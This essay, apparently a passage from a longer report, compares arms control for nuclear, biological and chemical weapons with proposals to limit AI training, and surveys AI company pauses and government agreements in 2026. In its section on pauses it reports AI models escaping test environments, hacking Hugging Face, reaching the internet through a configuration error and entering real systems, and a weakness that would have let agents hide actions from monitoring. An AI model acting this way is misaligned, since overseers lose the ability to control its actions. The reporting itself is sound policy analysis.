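Later events have also made giving up the bomb look less attractive. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for assurances that its borders would be respected. (Moscow had kept the launch codes.) Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

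The nuclear cases support half of what Barnett and colleagues claim. Nobody stopped the states that wanted the bomb most and could afford it, and the first of them needed only about three years of full-scale work. But governments kept the number of owners far below the number of states that could have built it, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is a considerable success, because the weapon becomes more dangerous with each new owner.

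### Biological weapons

A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, though many signatories reserved the right to retaliate with them. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon went further and ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. The decision was partly self-interested, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and government advisers saw that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing.

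The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. It is a prevention treaty, since members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But it permits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose, and a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

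The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask it for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused might have a veto. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching violators.

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes. Biopreparat and its military partners employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated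 meat, and American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

For about twenty years, one superpower had given up biological weapons while the other was building the largest such programme in history. Anyone who predicted in 1972 that a treaty without inspections would restrain only honest states would have been right about the Soviet Union. But the United States suffered no military disaster as a result. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, so they never offered the quick and overwhelming advantage that Barnett and colleagues think defeats every ban. These drawbacks also limit what the convention's successes can prove. No state today admits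 to having biological weapons, but that may be partly because generals never found much use for them.

### Chemical weapons

Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War and again in the 1980s, when Iraq attacked Iranian troops with them and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It prohibits the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

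The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the biological convention, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons, and inspectors watch them destroy every shell and tank of agent. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, although none has ever done so.

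Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, because burning or neutralising nerve agents safely was slow and expensive. This is the clearest case of states destroying a whole declared category of weapons under inspection.

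Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons but did not declare all of them. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to attack, and under a plan that Russia helped to arrange, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN later concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. The government had kept some sarin or the means to make it. It did not have to hide chlorine, which water companies use to kill germs and which is illegal only when used as a weapon.

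Inspectors removed most of Syria's chemical weapons during its civil war, which probably saved many lives, but they couldn't prove that none remained. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons on civilians. Inspectors gained freer access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

### When restraint lapses

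Governments can also leave agreements that have worked. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned, and the treaty ended in 2019. Russia has since fired the Oreshnik, a new missile of this class, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. According to SIPRI, Russia is also building a base for the missile in Belarus.

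The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has a similar weakness because Russia, China and the United States never joined. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines there, Russia's neighbours began to doubt that they could safely do without them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which could not legally withdraw during a war, declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. About 160 members remain, most of them far from Russia.

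The largest lapse was in the limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years (*A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

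Both governments said they wanted something to replace the expired treaty. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, the day after the treaty expired, the two sides agreed to start talks as soon as possible. Nearly eight months later, the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

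On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that they issued a "peace declaration" and committed to strategic stability. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* notes that they set no timetable. The promise is better than nothing and is the first to include all three leaders, but by late November 2026 no agreement had replaced New START.

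A treaty between two parties gets harder to renew when a third catches up, as China's buildup shows. SIPRI estimates that China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, but even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China has little reason to accept limits that would keep its arsenal smaller than theirs, and the United States doesn't want a treaty with Russia that leaves China unrestricted.

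The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. Most of the continuing decline has come from dismantling retired warheads, while the stockpiles available for use grew by roughly 130 in the past year, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). In May 2026 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document. Haggag sees this as further weakening the treaty's central bargain, in which other states forgo nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

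The table compares the agreements by what they achieved, whether inspectors checked them, and who is known or alleged to have broken them.

| Weapon and agreement | What restraint achieved | Inspections | Known or alleged violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early national nuclear programmes (Baruch Plan, 1946) | Nothing; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Proposed but never agreed | None, since the plan never took effect |
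| Spread of nuclear weapons (NPT, since 1970) | Delayed, and limited in number to nine states | Yes, but stronger powers are optional | Iraq, Libya and North Korea; the IAEA's board has found Iran non-compliant |
| American and Russian long-range warheads (New START, 2011–2026) | Limited in number until February 2026 | Yes, until 2020 | Russia refused to resume inspections |
| Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles (1988–2019) | Prevented for about 30 years in two countries | Yes, until 2001 | Russia, according to the United States |
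| Biological weapons (since 1975) | Limited in use; production continued in secret | No | Soviet Union, on a very large scale |
| Chemical weapons (since 1997) | Limited in number and use; members destroyed all declared stocks | Yes | Syria; Russia, which Britain blames for a 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury |
| Anti-personnel landmines (since 1999) | Limited in number and use among members; five left in 2025–2026 | No; members report on themselves | Yemen, which admitted laying mines in 2011 |

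## When agreements to hold back succeed, and how AI compares

Most weapons have never come under any agreement. States usually build what they can afford, and in 2016 they spent about 2.2% of world output on their armed forces. Two rivals who both arm are often worse off than if neither had, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Political scientists have tried to explain why rivals rarely agree to stop, and what was different when they did.

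### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse unlimited inspections because inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also learn how to attack the country. An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected state, and often no level of inspection meets both conditions. Arms control failures are usually explained by each side expecting the other to cheat. They consider this incomplete, because a state could remove the suspicion by letting inspectors go anywhere.

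In their model, state B might arm in secret while state A watches. Let a be the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d the chance that A detects it in that period if it hasn't yet succeeded. A gives B a reward R for complying and withdraws it if B's cheating comes to light. (Success always comes to light, because B wants to use its new power as leverage.) Having the weapon is worth G more to B than being caught and punished, and each attempt costs c. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, B complies if

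R(a + d(1 − a)) ≥ aG − c

Suppose that R is 10, G is 100 and c is 1. If a is 5%, A needs at least a 37% chance of detecting the programme. If B can use civilian factories to raise a to 10%, A needs at least an 89% chance. Suppose also that inspections good enough to give A more than a 60% chance would also let A learn how to win a war. An agreement is then possible when a is 5% but not when it is 10%.

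Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could easily count them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made civil aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they already had in defeated Germany. But British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". They worried that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

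Iraq shows how badly this can go. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which was helping his opponents, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

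Better verification techniques can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on the same terms. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This proposal helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

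In the model, A always punishes the cheating it detects. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. North Korea is a good example of cheating that was detected but drew no adequate response. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before its inspections matter. Friendly relations don't seem to be necessary, since War on the Rocks notes that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman argues that social unrest or a change of leader can create an opening for a deal.

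### When civil and military versions look alike

In later work on this theory, political scientists studied which technologies make inspection hardest. They sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look closely if the two versions look alike, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

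Navies and merchants use ships for many purposes, but a battleship is easy to recognise, so spies were enough to check compliance. Civil and military nuclear plants, by contrast, look alike, but nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could admit inspectors without revealing much else. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but mentioned no wider military risk.

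Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since about 1970 are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement covering any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration thought that inspections close enough to determine whether a spacecraft was a weapon would reveal too much about American forces.

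The scholars who sorted these technologies expect AI to belong with spacecraft and cyber weapons. Military and civil AI systems may differ only in their code, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. The scholars suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage. A late response might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be useless against an AI system that had already escaped human control.

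Their prediction about AI goes beyond their evidence. They left enabling technologies such as electricity and microprocessors out of the 24, and AI resembles those more than it resembles a drone. They also had military AI in mind, but an agreement could limit every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to tell civil models from military ones. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Spies could have verified that ban, but the powers would have lost the vehicles' value to the civil economy. A limit on all large training runs has the same drawback, since it would also prevent some useful and safe models.

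### Whether states want a limit and can keep to it

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare attempts at restraint from ancient bans on poison to the landmine treaty. They conclude that a limit must be desirable and feasible to succeed. It is desirable if the weapon's cruelty, or the instability it causes, outweighs its military value. States have been readier to give up poison gas than nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more useful. A limit is feasible if the line is clear, states can comply and can see whether others do, and only a few countries need to agree.

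They also find that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules about use. Bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held. Early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their targets collapsed in wartime, when commanders found them impractical. This is a problem for controlling how AI is used, at least in war. Complicated rules can work in peacetime, as the American and Soviet missile treaties did, but those treaties needed only two parties.

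Rules made early can miss the harm they were meant to prevent. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the ban did not cover. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise states to define a ban on a new weapon by its intended effect instead of its technical details. A compute threshold is a technical detail, although it is much easier to measure than intent.

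Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI impractical, much like an agreement on "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. But governments of that period did agree to limit particular products of industry, and Scharre and Lamberth think governments could do the same for particular military uses of AI. Their framework is a sensible checklist, but they don't specify how much each factor counts, so it can fit almost any outcome after the event. The landmine treaty, for example, is an exception to their rule about simplicity, because its definitions are complicated.

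### Where AI differs from earlier cases

AI's usefulness makes restraint much harder. Giving up blinding lasers meant losing one minor weapon, but a state that gave up military AI would lose better maintenance, faster intelligence analysis and many other benefits as well as weapons. Both its generals and its companies would have to make sacrifices.

Profits also make it harder to hold back from AI. Maas finds that single actors were helped to hold back from past technologies when development took many uncertain steps with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks these features are weak or missing in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made joint weapons bans possible. An AI company can sell each model while it trains the next, whereas a nuclear-powered aircraft could not be sold until it was finished.

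The physical side of AI is more favourable. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (He is not the Barnett who wrote for Mechanize.) A handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and circuit-printing machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The United States and China dominate development, so an agreement between them and their allies would cover most of it. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, which would make it harder to recruit a team of them without anyone noticing.

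The danger AI poses to its own builders may also help an agreement succeed, as it did with germ weapons, but only if leaders believe the danger is real. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until somebody used them. If governments need a comparable demonstration of the danger of superintelligence, it may come too late.

### Counting training runs

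According to Peter Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difference between making bomb material and turning it into a bomb. Making the material takes large, slow plants that are hard to disguise. Building the bomb takes less space and time, could happen at many military bases, and can look like ordinary tests of explosives. They conclude that a ban on making the material would be easier to verify than a ban on building the bomb.

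A limit on large training runs would have the same advantage. Inspectors could concentrate on the biggest data centres and ask how much computation had been used for training at each. To enforce a limit on use, they would have to learn what far more machines were doing and for what purpose.

If a developer broke the limit even once, the damage might be permanent. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training also leaves copies on many chips. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching it being cut up, but nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model's weights is gone.

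Training runs will also become harder to count. Each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 of today's chips. About 400 would be enough after five years at the slower rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the faster one. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites, and letting a finished model work longer on a problem can increase its abilities without further training. So a limit that was easy to verify at first would have to become stricter every year, unless governments also restricted research into better methods.

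### Bombs and software

People who favour an agreement on AI often compare it with nuclear arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear weapons policy as a template. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more cautious. It lists plausible similarities, such as the need to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and count dual-use equipment across a whole country. But it says states would probably accept only less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority at the time.

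The comparison with nuclear weapons is reasonable for chips, which few organisations can make, as with enrichment plants, but poor for AI models. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, but nobody has found a minimum amount of computation for a dangerous model. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, which a stolen bomb doesn't allow. A ban on superintelligence would also have to stop the first builder, which no nuclear agreement did.

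AI resembles a bomb programme while a developer is training a model, but it resembles software once the weights exist. Opponents of an agreement compare AI with software, such as the encryption programs that spread despite American restrictions. Like the genie metaphor, this comparison fits existing models better than future ones, because a programmer with an ordinary computer could write an encryption program but could not train a frontier model.

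A pessimist can accept all this and still expect an agreement to fail. The United States and China would have to open some of their most valuable commercial sites, and perhaps secret military ones, to each other's inspectors. Counting chips would become less useful every year, and one hidden violation could produce a model that anyone could copy. An optimist would reply that inspectors need to find only large training runs, that a violator would have few places to buy chips, and that a state which fears superintelligence has little reason to build it in secret. Peter Barnett adds that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, although those sites held far fewer unrelated secrets than a data centre.

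The optimist has the better argument about a narrow limit on the largest training runs, if governments agree on it while those runs still need huge data centres. The pessimist is probably right about any attempt to limit AI in general, or to introduce a limit after dangerous training has become cheap.

### What governments could still change

Governments can't make AI less useful or its weights harder to copy, but they can influence several of the other factors. The table gives Peter Barnett's judgement of how reversible each unfavourable change would be, and lists measures he discusses.

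| Change that would weaken restraint | Could governments reverse it? | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks | With difficulty | Record existing chips, stop smuggling, and steer small buyers towards rented computing |
| More countries learn to make advanced chips | With difficulty | Restrict exports of chip-making machines |
| Better methods make training cheaper | Almost impossible | Restrict some research as part of an agreement |
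| A developer trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Require developers to report what their models can do |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | Exchange information with rivals and develop less intrusive checks |

Export restrictions keep chip production in few hands for a time, but they also give the excluded countries a reason to build their own industry. Less intrusive checks would be valuable because they address the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. A device that showed whether chips were training a model, without revealing anything about the model itself, would do for a data centre what the sensor did for the missile factory. Peter Barnett says that such devices must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

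He also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to start early, which means paying for chip tracking and inspection technology before they know whether they will want to use it.

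## Pauses and agreements in AI so far

Since 2023, campaigners have asked for pauses in AI, companies have announced several, and the American and Chinese governments have begun discussing the risks. This record is more direct evidence than the history of battleships or nerve gas because it concerns the companies and governments that would have to hold back. But it covers less than four years, and outsiders know much of it only from what the companies have chosen to publish.

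### Letters and conditional offers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter rather than agreeing to its request.

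Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a later, more demanding campaign. In late 2025 a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and the public supported it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Under this offer, DeepMind gives up nothing until everybody else accepts. Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, saw no sign that the companies could arrange a pause by themselves and wanted the British government to lead.

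In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. By June it was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

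### Pauses after accidents

The first pauses that companies carried out followed accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs and tests continued.

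OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders may have thought training was still paused. That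 autumn OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision limited the model's use but not its development.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review and found several further weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Their review also did not check whether training had stopped.

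Anthropic had accidents too, when Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. It paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. For several weeks it also paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual check or better monitoring software, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

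Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Fortune, 2026) compares the two companies' pauses. Each company was responding mainly to its own accidents, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. Anthropic's old pledge doesn't explain its pause either, since the company had dropped the pledge six months before.

These episodes are fairly weak evidence of restraint, since OpenAI stopped in order to start again safely. Still, they show that some pauses are possible despite competition. A two-week stop uses up little of a lead measured in months, and continuing in an insecure laboratory might have harmed OpenAI more. Its situation may therefore not have been a prisoner's dilemma, in which the player who stops alone gets the worst payoff.

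### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next decision is better evidence. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended.

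Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than 6–12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead over Chinese developers.

Anthropic delayed training that had not yet begun, though some reports called this a pause in training. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic says it will wait longer if its security is not good enough in January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment. This move may slow Anthropic more than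 the six-week delay does, because the staff could stay in their new jobs after pretraining starts.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in its filing to go public. It warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The blog accepts that something was probably moved, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but it doubts that the delay cost much. Anthropic brought out new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. (Index funds were about to have to buy the shares, so the essay may not have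 caused the rise.)

The complaint about checking is fair, but the complaint about cost is weaker because the models Anthropic sold that autumn had been trained earlier. Any loss from starting the next model late would appear in 2027.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait limits developers to about four generations a year and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast the AI systems work. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly slow a company that takes months to train each model.

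| What the company held back | How long | What prompted it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face | Resumed in August 2026 |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks; some for longer | Claude models entered real systems during tests | Mostly resumed by 31 August 2026 |
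| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Due to start in January 2027 |

News reports on Anthropic's delay mention no rival that matched it.

### Pacing instead of pausing

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development, but not about stopping it. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing it untenable, because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

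The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes three steps he proposed. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with China, while still restricting its access to advanced chips.

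Evaluators inside a company could check whether it had paused, which would address the complaint that nobody can verify a pause. They might also avoid some of the problems Coe and Vaynman found with arms inspections, because a company reveals less by letting in a neutral evaluator than a state does by letting in its enemy. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else to do so, and says it has begun working with them.

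Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let evaluators in too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." As Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither man endorsed the whole plan. Letting evaluators in is the easiest part to accept, because a company can do it and keep training at full speed.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written three days after Amodei's essay, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, each wanting some assurance about the others before it slows down. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. (Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.)

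Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, by which he means acceptance of the inevitability premise. He says this is why its leaders talk about pacing development rather than pausing it indefinitely. They still think delay is worthwhile, so even people inside the industry who accept the premise do not treat it as a reason to do nothing about development.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. These are mainly reasons not to want a pause. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it assumes that authoritarian states would not join one. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI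 was impossible, so he evidently thinks a single company can stop.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks a slowdown within the United States alone would not be enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which is much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland and Amodei agree that a slowdown by one country can last only as long as its lead, but they disagree about how long making superintelligence safe would take, and nobody has a reliable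 estimate.

### What governments have agreed

The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

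*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 21 September Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". At the same meeting, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but said that countries should also license AI developers and halt work on recursive self-improvement.

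Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious. Shortly before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

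Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He made no commitment to slow development. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American broadcaster VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

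These talks may still be useful. A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who have compared testing methods will find it easier to discuss inspections later. But the understanding about military decisions limits only how AI is used, so a state could honour it while training ever more capable models. As of early December 2026, no known agreement committed rival developers or states to a binding limit on AI development that outsiders could verify.

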